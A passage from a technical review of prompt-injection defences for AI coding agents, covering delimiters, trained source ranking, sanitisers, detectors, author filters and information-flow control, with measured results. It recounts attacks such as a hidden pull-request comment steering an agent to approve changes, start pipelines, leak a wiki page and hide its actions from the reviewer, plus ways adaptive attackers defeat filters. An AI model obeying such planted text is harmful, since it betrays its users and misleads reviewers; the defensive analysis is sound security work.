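| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% → 1% | 96% → 99% | 73% → 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 0% | 75% → 47% | 72% → 76% |

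For three of the four models, the delimiters gave almost no protection against an attacker who could keep trying. They didn't slow the attacker down much either. The median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 tries without delimiters and 14 with them.

The paper concludes that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, but with GPT-5 Mini the delimiters prevented the attack from succeeding in about 22 of the 80 scenarios, which is hard to attribute to chance. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would raise the attack success rate, but a defence that forces an attacker to make more attempts has some value when each attempt is a pull request that a maintainer might notice.

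GPT-5 Mini's results also show that testing with a fixed attack can be misleading. The model never followed the standard injected text, but it followed an adapted version in three quarters of the scenarios when untrusted text was unmarked. The median successful attack took 58 tries, so a test limited to 15 would have missed more than half of the successes.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked one AgentDojo scenario with and without spotlighting, and didn't know whether a defence was in place. They produced 265 successful attacks against the version with spotlighting. For four of the six model settings, a larger share of submissions succeeded with spotlighting than without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8 to 43.7 percent, but with Grok 4 it fell from 10.9 to 2.7 percent.

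The results show that people could beat the marking without knowing it was there. These shares don't prove that marking makes models more vulnerable, because the competition rewarded short attacks. People who had found an attack that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each version that worked counted as another success.

Nasr and colleagues did not test datamarking or encoding, which did much better in 2024. Nobody has reported an equally strong adaptive attack on either method with a current coding agent, so their resistance to one is unknown. Hines and colleagues identified weaknesses in simple versions of both. For instance, if the program puts markers only where there are spaces, text without spaces escapes the marking. They recommended placing the markers at random positions instead.

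### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can also train the model to give some sources more authority than others. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the system prompt first, then the user, then tool output. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's later version, which adds a level for application developers between the system prompt and the user.

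Their rule starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and goes through the sources from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that source i's instructions allow, then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none is.

In other words, the model follows a lower source's instruction when it is compatible with everything above it, and otherwise ignores it.

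This rule handles the first three steps of the bug report well, because installing packages and creating a spreadsheet are compatible with fixing the crash. But installing the suspicious package, the fourth step, is also compatible with fixing the crash, so the rule allows it. The rule does block a planted request to publish credentials if the system prompt forbids publishing them, because no response can satisfy both. The ranking therefore protects only against actions that a higher-ranked source has forbidden. A trained model may be stricter than the rule as written, since Guo and colleagues also treated tool output as untrusted and tested whether their model ignored harmful instructions in it.

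Researchers trained GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good responses. Each task had a simple rule from a higher-priority source, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and a program that checked whether the response broke it. An attacking model wrote a conflicting message from a lower-priority source, tried it on the model in training, and revised it, so the attacks became harder as the model improved. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. When the researchers left those tasks out, the model's helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

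| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resisted OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisted attacks in CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers could revise their attacks and earned a bonus for succeeding. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one, and their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5 to 0.4 percent. This is good evidence that the training helped, though the attackers were trying to make the model break a higher-ranked rule, not to hijack a coding agent through a tool. The perfect score on the injection test is weaker evidence because its attacks were fixed in advance. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model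 against the finished one, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising.

Earlier training methods did much worse against adaptive attacks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search by Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96 percent. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that current models resist attacks mostly because the attacks resemble ones from training. They say this resistance doesn't carry over to new attacks, whereas resistance based on recognising that text came from a tool does. Generating new attacks during training, as OpenAI did, should make memorising them harder, but Guo and colleagues didn't examine which kind of resistance their model had learned.

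More recent models resist prompt injection much better than those in the 2025 experiments, as the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 5 suggest. The published figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning to rank sources. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still describes the ranking as brittle in recent evaluations of commercial models.

Ranking can also work against the developer when the host mislabels text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to give more weight to system and user text will do the same for anything with those labels. This may partly explain why most models in *GitInject* followed a stranger's configuration file. A model that ranks its sources correctly would be more likely to follow a file that the agent has loaded as the project's own instructions.

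### What the missing wrapper could have changed

None of these experiments used the Azure DevOps server, so they can't establish how likely Microsoft's wrapper would have been to stop Manifold's attack, though they do narrow down the possibilities.

The wrapper might have helped considerably or not at all, depending on the model, against an attacker who plants one text and never revises it. The test by Nguyen and colleagues is the closest match, because it used agents with a shell and put delimiters around the text they read. The drop it found, from 58.2 to 25.7 percent, is probably near the upper end of what to expect, since the test used small models and cases chosen for their vulnerability. The test in *AgentShield* suggests little or no benefit for a model that seldom follows planted instructions anyway.

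The agent program may matter as much as the delimiters. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test agent and repeated them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with the same models. Only 102 of 456 (22 percent) worked again. Manifold's attack worked in both Claude Code and Copilot CLI, despite whatever protection those programs provided.

Someone with write access to a project can open many pull requests, and retrying would quickly reduce the benefit of delimiters. If each attempt independently had a 25.7 percent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 59 percent of the time, about as often as a single attempt without delimiters.

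The server's code is public, so a careful attacker could run a copy with the wrapper in place and revise the text until an agent followed it, without experimenting on the victim. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that this would work against many models, with GPT-5 Mini as a partial exception.

The wrapper would therefore probably have stopped some careless attacks, and it would have required little effort from reviewers. The Hacker News similarly concluded that spotlighting makes attacks harder but does not fully prevent them. A test of the server with and without the wrapper should also include a third version, in which the host's system prompt explains the delimiters. The attacker should be allowed to revise the text separately against each version.

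## Experiments with removing or screening untrusted text

Microsoft's wrapper would have left the attacker's text in the model's context, whereas a filter removes some or all of that text before it gets there. Suppose a stranger's pull request on a public repository contains a title, a visible request to run the tests, and two HTML comments. One comment is a planted instruction, and the other is a note from the project's template instructing AI agents to leave one section for a human to fill in. The table shows what an agent would receive after each of four kinds of filter.

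| Filter | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|
| None | Everything |
| Sanitising that removes hidden text | The title and the request to run the tests |
| Returning only the fields a task needs | For an agent that counts open pull requests, a number |
| Detector, a classifier that looks for injected instructions | Everything, or nothing if the detector raises an alarm |
| Filtering by author | Nothing, unless a maintainer has vouched for the author or the pull request |

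### Removing text that people can't see

The GitHub MCP server has sanitised issues and pull requests by default since December 2025. According to GitHub (2025), it removes invisible Unicode characters, unsafe HTML tags and attributes, and code-block text that the web page doesn't display.

In the replay by Nakibly and Babo, no model obeyed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. Removing them also means that the person and the agent read nearly the same text, which makes a human check somewhat useful again. Microsoft's advice to review a change first would be reasonable if the agent received only what the web page displays.

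Removing hidden text doesn't stop an instruction written in plain view, because the person and the model already see the same text. GitHub's tester typed instructions into the visible body of an issue, and Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review used a pull request's title. A maintainer who read either one might have become suspicious, but a workflow that starts automatically can run before anyone reads the text.

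Sanitising also removes legitimate text. Deleting every HTML comment removes notes like the one in the example and disables the markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo decoded all 1,797 passages of invisible Unicode in two million READMEs and found that almost all were harmless, such as flag emojis and a character that Persian and Arabic spelling requires. Only one contained a message to AI agents, a request to praise a contributor's work. Of the 107 repositories with hidden text for AI in their READMEs, 105 put it in HTML comments, so a filter that handles only invisible characters would miss nearly all of it.

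Filters that remove HTML tags can easily damage code, because many programming languages also use angle brackets. The GitHub MCP server's filter at one point turned `mut_raw_ptr<int>` into `mut_raw_ptr`, dropping part of a type. A proposed repair put placeholders around code so that the filter would skip it. The repair then also had to stop outsiders from typing the placeholders themselves, just as an attacker might copy a delimiter.

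### Removing the instructions themselves

Some sanitisers look for instructions in both visible and hidden text. *SPILLWAY* (2026) does this using fixed rules, without calling a model. It removes imitations of the markers between roles, and substitutes a placeholder for text that addresses the agent about its task or dictates a tool call. A separate layer blocks harmful actions, so the sanitiser's job is to keep the agent working for the user. One rule looks for the exact template that a benchmark puts around its injections, so a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the sanitiser stops attacks in other formats.

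*CommandSans* (2025) removes the words that form an instruction and leaves the surrounding data. With GPT-4o on the InjecAgent benchmark, it lowered the attack success rate from 8.6 to 4.3 percent for basic attacks and from 3.5 to 1.1 percent for a set of more explicit attacks. In a bug report, however, such a sanitiser might also remove the steps for reproducing a crash.

Telling the sanitiser what the user asked for can reduce this problem. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, gave a language model the user's task and had it rewrite every tool output without the suspicious parts. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 57.7 percent to zero. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.0 to 74.1 percent.

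The paper reports no false alarms, but its count must leave out some harmful deletions. The researchers examined nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the sanitiser and found that the sanitiser had deleted necessary text in two of them. They attributed the drop in the other seven to the agent's own mistakes.

The researchers then attacked their own sanitiser in three stages, using AgentDojo's tasks for the chat service Slack. They began with a standard attack, then tried seven templates that disguised the instruction as ordinary data. Finally, they used a language model that had information about the defence and revised its attack over ten rounds. They ran each later stage only on the cases where the earlier attacks had failed.

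| Defence | Standard attack | Added by disguised attacks | Added by adaptive attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitiser | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |

PromptArmor is an earlier defence that uses a model to find injections and a program to cut them out. Most of its failures came from attacks that were not adapted to it but were written in a different style from the benchmark's. The rewriting sanitiser did better, but it still let through three attacks in ten after stopping every one in the standard test. The attacker also had only ten rounds, compared with the 800 tries that Nasr and colleagues allowed against delimiters.

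### Returning only the fields a task needs

A server can leave out untrusted text instead of screening it. A pull request's title, description and branch name can contain sentences written by the contributor, unlike its number, dates and status. An agent that lists pull requests with failing tests needs only their numbers. If the server returns nothing else, none of the contributor's text, hidden or visible, enters the agent's context. Some tools in the audit of MCP servers had this protection by accident.

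How much removing text hinders an agent depends on the task. A review agent needs the description, and a triage agent needs the text of the issues to sort them. The developer of a server also has to choose which fields to return before knowing what users will ask for, which favours returning everything. Separate tools for the status and the full text would let an agent request less, though it might still request the full text even when it doesn't need it.

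An agent that writes programs to call its tools can choose the fields itself. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared this approach with ordinary tool calls in a pilot with one agent and six tasks. Attacks succeeded in 14.8 percent of 108 runs with ordinary calls and 9.3 percent of 108 runs with programs, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Detectors on tool outputs

A detector is usually a small classifier that scores each tool output. If the score passes a threshold, the host drops the output or stops and asks a person. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

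In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026; not the Liu who tested rule files) tested 15 detectors on outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. To get outputs certain to be harmless, Liu replayed each benchmark's correct tool calls without a language model. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the harmless version. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

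The table gives results for six detectors. The false alarm figures are for each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if any of its harmless outputs raised an alarm. For the detection rates, Liu set the threshold so that 1 percent of harmless outputs raised an alarm.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
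|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard scored best on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 inputs from that benchmark. But at its default threshold, it would stop most AgentDojo tasks that contain nothing malicious. It gave its highest score to a message saying that a password had been updated.

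A detector's performance seems to depend on whether it was trained on text with the same form as an agent's tool outputs. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. It caught 52.1 percent of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8 percent of those with new ones, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs was trained on tool outputs and documents with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the test attacks in that data.

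Neither agent benchmark covers software development, and false alarms may be harder to avoid on GitHub. Removing the markup from harmless READMEs cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 24.6 to 5.6 percent, which suggests that tables, badges and links had triggered the alarms. Security reports and test files that quote real injections would also cause false alarms, as they did for the keyword search on GitHub.

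The attacks were fixed in advance, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a more demanding test for web agents and their defences. The test starts with an injection found on a page. After each failed attack, one program works out why it failed and another revises it. A similar test of Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender, with injections placed in issues and build logs, would be more informative for coding agents than another fixed benchmark.

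Small false-alarm rates also add up over a session. If each harmless output independently has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm, an agent that reads 100 such outputs has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1 percent per output, the chance is about 9.5 percent.

### One attack in 3.3 million

The rarity of attacks makes most alarms false, even with a good detector. If p is the share of items that are attacks, f the false-alarm rate and d the detection rate, then

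false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (dp).

The GitHub census found about one attack in 3.3 million items. At that rate, a detector that caught every attack but had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each true one. If it caught only 82.2 percent of attacks, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, the ratio would be about 4,000 to one. Liu measured that detection rate with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which would raise the ratio to about 40,000 to one. To raise only one false alarm per true one, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 3.3 million.

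Current tests are too small to establish even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Wolf Defender raised no false alarms on τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2 percent. In the pilot reported in *Beyond Plain MCP*, screening roughly halved the attack success rate and blocked none of 343 harmless calls, but a screen with a true false-alarm rate of 0.9 percent could also have blocked none. The same person wrote both the attacks and the defence in that pilot.

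The average across GitHub is the wrong base rate for a popular project, though. The Gemini CLI repository received four hidden attacks between March and August 2026. If it had received 10,000 items in that time, a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would have produced ten false alarms, or 2.5 per attack, which maintainers could check by hand. Counting visible attacks, which the census left out, would raise the base rate further.

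The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic, a detector scans file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools before they enter the context. When something looks like an injection, the detector leaves the text in place and adds a warning for the agent. A false alarm then adds a few words to the context instead of making the task fail, so the detection threshold can be lower. But as with delimiters, the protection depends on the model acting on the warning.

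### Filtering by author

The GitHub MCP server now has a filter, called lockdown mode, that screens text by author and that users have to turn on. It resembles a filter proposed after Invariant's attack. In public repositories, lockdown mode returns an error if the agent requests an issue or pull request from someone who can't push code, and it leaves such people's comments and reviews out of discussions. It stops visible instructions as well as hidden ones, without having to interpret the text.

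Lockdown mode also hides legitimate reports, so GitHub's documentation lists issue triage, planning and spam detection among the jobs for which maintainers can turn it off. The filter is therefore poorly suited to triage agents, which were the most common specific target in the census.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in GitHub Actions, has a more flexible version called integrity filtering. According to GitHub, it gives each item one of these levels:

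- **Merged:** changes that maintainers have accepted into the main code, whoever wrote them.
- **Approved:** items from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository.
- **Unapproved:** items from other contributors, including first-time ones.
- **None:** everything else, such as an issue from an account with no history in the project.

Maintainers set the lowest level that an agent may read. The default for public repositories is "approved". They can promote a single item with a label or, if they enable the feature, with a thumbs-up. The system logs everything it removes, so maintainers can check whether they have set the level too high. GitHub's example maintenance agent lowers the level to "unapproved" so that it can read contributors' issues.

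GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that judging content alone is a "cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers keep rephrasing. Filtering by author has a different weakness, because an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets that maintainer's trust level. The filter would also do little against an attack like Manifold's, because a company's project is usually private, and in private projects every item counts as approved and no filter applies by default. If an item promoted by label stays promoted after a later edit, an outsider could also change the text after a maintainer had approved it, as Fendley and colleagues described. GitHub's documentation doesn't cover that case.

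An ordinary programming error can also make an author check give the wrong result. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes a flaw in lockdown mode on shared GitHub MCP servers. The server ran every user's author checks with the credentials of whoever had connected first. Docker's *CVE 2026 48529* adds that the server could therefore pass an outsider's text to the model as safe.

The Claude Code GitHub Action checks who starts the agent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, only a person with write access can start it from an issue or pull request, unless the project lists exceptions. This prevents strangers from starting the agent, but a maintainer who asks Claude to fix a stranger's issue passes the check and gives Claude the stranger's text.

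CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* explains that the action also ignores comments written or edited after the event that started it. This prevents an outsider from swapping a harmless comment for a malicious one. But CodeAnt AI found a mismatch between this time limit and the permission check. Someone with only triage rights, who can label issues but not change code, could exploit this mismatch to get text into a run that could write to the repository.

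### Checking what leaves

A filter can also examine what the agent sends. GitHub's hosted MCP server scans the arguments of tool calls for passwords, keys and other credentials when the calls involve public repositories. It blocks a call if it finds one, but the user can usually override the block. Credentials often have a fixed format, which makes them much easier to recognise than an instruction in English.

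GitHub acknowledges that the scan doesn't stop leaks of other private data. It would not have caught the salary and moving plans in Invariant's demonstration. Matching secrets by format can also miss ones that have been altered. When Microsoft attacked the Claude Code GitHub Action, GitHub's separate scanner for logs and comments missed the stolen API key because the agent had altered it first. A scan of tool calls that relies on the same kind of matching would probably have the same gap. When GitHub introduced its scan of tool calls, it covered only public repositories.

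Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a broader check, in which a language model strips each tool call of private data that the user's task doesn't require. The check lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.7 to 18.2 percent. It also removed details that the agent needed, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.0 to 70.0 percent. Combining the check with the sanitiser lowered that share to 58.4 percent and did not improve measured security, because the sanitiser alone stopped every attack in that test.

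### Where to put the filter

| Place | What the filter has to work with | What happens when someone adds a tool |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server | The meaning of each field and often its author | The server's developers have to cover it |
| Host or other client software | Every tool's output and the user's request, but often no author | A filter for general text covers it automatically |
| Gateway between the agent and its servers | Output from every connected server | A new data source needs rules for judging its authors |

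A server is the best place to select fields because its developers know which ones outsiders can fill in, but it is also where Microsoft's wrapper missed a tool. Lockdown mode has a similar weakness because its behaviour depends on which tool the agent calls, so someone must decide how it should handle each new tool. Buildkite avoids this problem for hidden characters and markup by sanitising every response in one place, but an author check still needs to find the author in each kind of record.

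A detector works better in the host or the model provider's software. Anthropic's scan covers files and shell output that never pass through an MCP server, and developers who connect a new server get that coverage without extra setup. But when an error report arrives as plain text, its author may be unknown, and the detector can then judge only the wording.

GitHub Agentic Workflows spreads its protections over several layers. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) puts the firewall in one layer and the removal of secrets from the agent's output in another. The author filter is in a gateway, where a "guard" for each data source assigns trust levels and a general component compares them. GitHub Next says that adding a source such as the issue tracker Jira requires a new guard but no change to the general component. The same policy applies when the agent uses GitHub's command-line program, which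 could easily bypass a filter on the MCP server alone.

Somebody still has to write each guard and update it when the source changes. For a service like Sentry, which accepts error reports from anonymous visitors, a guard could only mark the whole report as untrusted. A company that runs its own gateway could set the gateway to withhold output from any source without a guard. A developer who connected a new server would then notice the missing guard immediately, because the agent would receive nothing from that server.

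## Designs that limit what an injected agent can do

Delimiters, filters and training lower the chance that an agent obeys injected instructions. Other designs limit the damage when it does obey them. These range from access tokens limited to one project to systems that track where every piece of text came from.

### The case for expecting some injections to succeed

The argument for such designs has four premises:

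1. An agent that reads outside text will sometimes obey it. Adaptive attackers have beaten most of the defences that researchers tried on them, and a test can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of.
2. An attacker who steers the agent can do whatever the agent can do for its user. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers this as a rule of thumb, and adds that a model's own mistake can do the same harm.
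3. One success can be enough. A company can replace a stolen key, but it can't make a published page secret again.
4. Ordinary software outside the model can refuse a tool call, whatever the model has read.

If these claims are true, developers should choose an agent's permissions as though an attacker might use them. In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

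Recent results challenge premise 1 the most. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it evaluated resisted all 105 of its AgentDojo attacks with no outside rules. In the test with 720 failed attempts that Willison described, only 0.09 percent of attacks worked on the newest Claude models, even with Claude Code's automatic checks switched off. But the premise requires only that attacks occasionally succeed, and 0.09 percent is about one attack in 1,100. *Language-Based Agent Control* also notes that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

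The main objection is that such limits take away what makes agents useful. The Record mentions a fix whose own author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents." *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation or release selected private information, and that a cautious rule can block both. The objection is about how much usefulness is lost, not about the premises behind the limits, and that loss depends on how well the rules separate harmful calls from useful ones. For example, a rule that forbids all writing once the agent has read a stranger's text would be safe, but it would also prevent automatic bug fixing.

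### Labels and a check on every call

Information-flow control is an attempt at finer rules. The program around the model attaches a label to every value the agent handles, recording who could have written it (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality). Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how labels combine when a new text draws on two older ones, x and y:

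- writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y), because anyone who could write either source could have influenced the result;
- readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), because the result may reveal both sources.

Suppose the reviewer and a contributor may read a pull request, while the reviewer and a release manager may read a wiki page. Only the reviewer may read text based on both, and the contributor counts as one of its possible writers. Many systems simplify these reader and writer labels to public or private and trusted or untrusted.

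This bookkeeping is imprecise with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's answer. The program therefore has to give the answer the combined label of everything in the context, so one comment from a stranger makes all later output untrusted.

Before each tool call, the program compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential call only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The confidentiality rule allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is permitted to read the data. The model can't alter a label or skip the check, so an attacker can't get around the policy by wording an injection cleverly.

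### The Azure DevOps attack under these rules

In Manifold's attack, a contributor's hidden comment led a reviewer's agent to another project's pipeline and wiki. The program that runs such an agent could label each text with who wrote it and who may read it. The agent would always be allowed to read. It would need a trusted context to approve a change or start a pipeline, but it could post a comment as long as everyone who can see the comment may also read everything in the context.

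| Call | Label on the context before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the pull request | Trusted; holds only the reviewer's request | Allowed |
| Approve the pull request | Untrusted, because of the contributor's text | Blocked by the integrity rule |
| Start the Payments pipeline | Untrusted | Blocked by the integrity rule |
| Read the confidential wiki page | Untrusted | Allowed |
| Post the page as a comment | Untrusted; only the reviewer may read the combination | Blocked by the confidentiality rule, because the contributor can read comments |

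Stopping the attack requires both rules. The confidentiality rule alone would let the production release start. The integrity rule could also stop the leak if it covered comments, but then the agent couldn't post an honest review of a contributor's code without asking someone.

The attacker can still disrupt the ordinary review, because the confidentiality rule blocks it too once the wiki page is in the context. *Language-Based Agent Control* suggests that when a model reads untrusted data, its privileges should drop to those of the data's source. After reading the description, the agent would have only the contributor's rights, so Azure DevOps would refuse to return the wiki page in the first place. This is close to a common fix for a confused deputy.

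All this depends on fine-grained labels. Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental labels to GitHub's MCP server, which mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Those labels would have stopped Invariant's attack through a public issue. A similar scheme on Azure DevOps would probably miss Manifold's attack, because a company's projects are normally private. The description would count as trusted, so the approval and the pipeline run would pass. The wiki page and the comment would count as private, so the leak might pass too. To block this attack, the labels would have to distinguish one project's members from another's and mark content from a colleague with fewer rights as untrusted.

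### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and returns values for the program to use. For a code review, the program might look like this, much simplified:

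```python
pr = get_pull_request(number)
review = quarantined_model("Review this change", pr)
post_comment(number, review)
```

A planted instruction in the pull request reaches only the quarantined model. It can change the text in `review`, but it can't add a call to open a wiki page, because the program already exists. Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023. With this division alone, an attacker may still be able to change a value that matters, such as an email's recipient address. CaMeL therefore records each value's sources and permitted readers. Its interpreter, which runs the program, checks them against a policy before every tool call.

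FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model summarise it or give a restricted answer about it, such as yes or no. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. If the model reads the variable directly, the context takes on the stricter label.

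Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After correcting some of the benchmark's verdicts, they counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either. The checks alone make the basic agent secure, and the variables recover some of its usefulness. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

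| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding the checks to the basic agent lowers the average across the four settings from 84 percent to 42 percent, and FIDES raises it to 50 percent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, largely because o1 handled the variables better.

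Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear. The perfect security score therefore shows that the rules hold when the labels are right. Developers of a real product have to label fields without knowing which ones attacks will use, and they can overlook some, just as Microsoft's Azure DevOps developers overlooked pull requests when they added delimiters.

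Some of the lost tasks are ones the rules should block. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, much as a developer might ask an agent to follow a stranger's steps for reproducing a crash. Costa and colleagues class 43.8 percent of the banking tasks and 5 percent of the office tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right tool calls depend on what the agent finds. Debugging is largely data-dependent too, so the share of tasks that coding agents lose could be closer to banking's than to office work's. AgentDojo has no coding tasks, so it can't be used to check this.

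CaMeL also needs an exact description of the structure of each tool's output, because the privileged model has to write code that handles the output before any exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that AgentDojo's default tool descriptions lack these details, so it had to add them for every tool. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

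*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on five newer or cheaper models, using AgentDojo's fixed attacks and newly generated ones. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2 percent of ordinary tasks, and 50.4 percent of the fixed attacks against it succeeded. With CaMeL or DRIFT, the reported attack success rates were all below 7 percent, but task completion ranged from about 26 to 67 percent depending on the model and the defence.

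### What the guarantees leave out

These systems restrict the agent's actions, but an attacker may only want to change what it writes. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. FIDES would send that summary to the right person without breaking a rule. Similarly, a contributor could get a glowing review into the `review` variable in CaMeL's review program. The user could require every argument of a call to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't post any review of an outsider's code.

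Restricting the quarantined model to yes or no doesn't help when the question is whether a change is safe to merge, because that one answer is all the attacker needs to control. Eight of the 43 attacks in the GitHub census tried to get a false verdict of this kind, and a workflow that merges code based on the agent's answer would be exposed to them even with perfect labels. The merge decision has to depend on something the contributor can't write, such as a maintainer's approval.

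Manifold's planted comment also told the agent to leave its actions out of the summary for the reviewer. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so their policies wouldn't prevent that omission. The omission would matter less, though, because the calls the attacker wanted to hide would have failed.

Secrets can also leak through the choice of actions. FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. If two states of a company's data look identical to an outsider, they still look identical after the same sequence of tool calls runs on each. Because the guarantee applies to each sequence separately, it doesn't cover what an outsider learns from seeing which sequence the agent chose. An agent that picks between two permitted calls according to a secret reveals one bit each time. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every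 public action after the agent had read anything private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that an attacker can make such leaks efficient.

### Later systems and first products

Several systems from 2026 try to make information-flow control less restrictive or easier to adopt. *SPA* (2026) is for agents that keep their memory between requests, where old untrusted text could otherwise influence later work. It also points out that the guarantees of designs with detailed records of sources and permissions hold only if someone writes a correct and complete policy for each tool. *APPA* (2026) lets developers add labels gradually, so an agent can still use unlabeled tools.

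*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared rules enforced outside the model with an instruction in the agent's prompt. The injected text was disguised as a mandatory compliance audit. An agent instructed not to leak data still emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. Under each of two information-flow policies, the agent leaked nothing in five trials. One policy let the agent read any file and blocked an email only when both untrusted and sensitive data had entered the context.

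Products have begun to include these ideas as experiments. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In the announcement's example, an issue contains instructions for a triage agent to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The agent may read the file, but reading it makes the agent's context private, and the comment tool accepts only public data.

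A developer still has to label each source, and the framework treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. Forgetting a label therefore leaves a gap much like the one left by the missing wrapper in the Azure DevOps server. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default.

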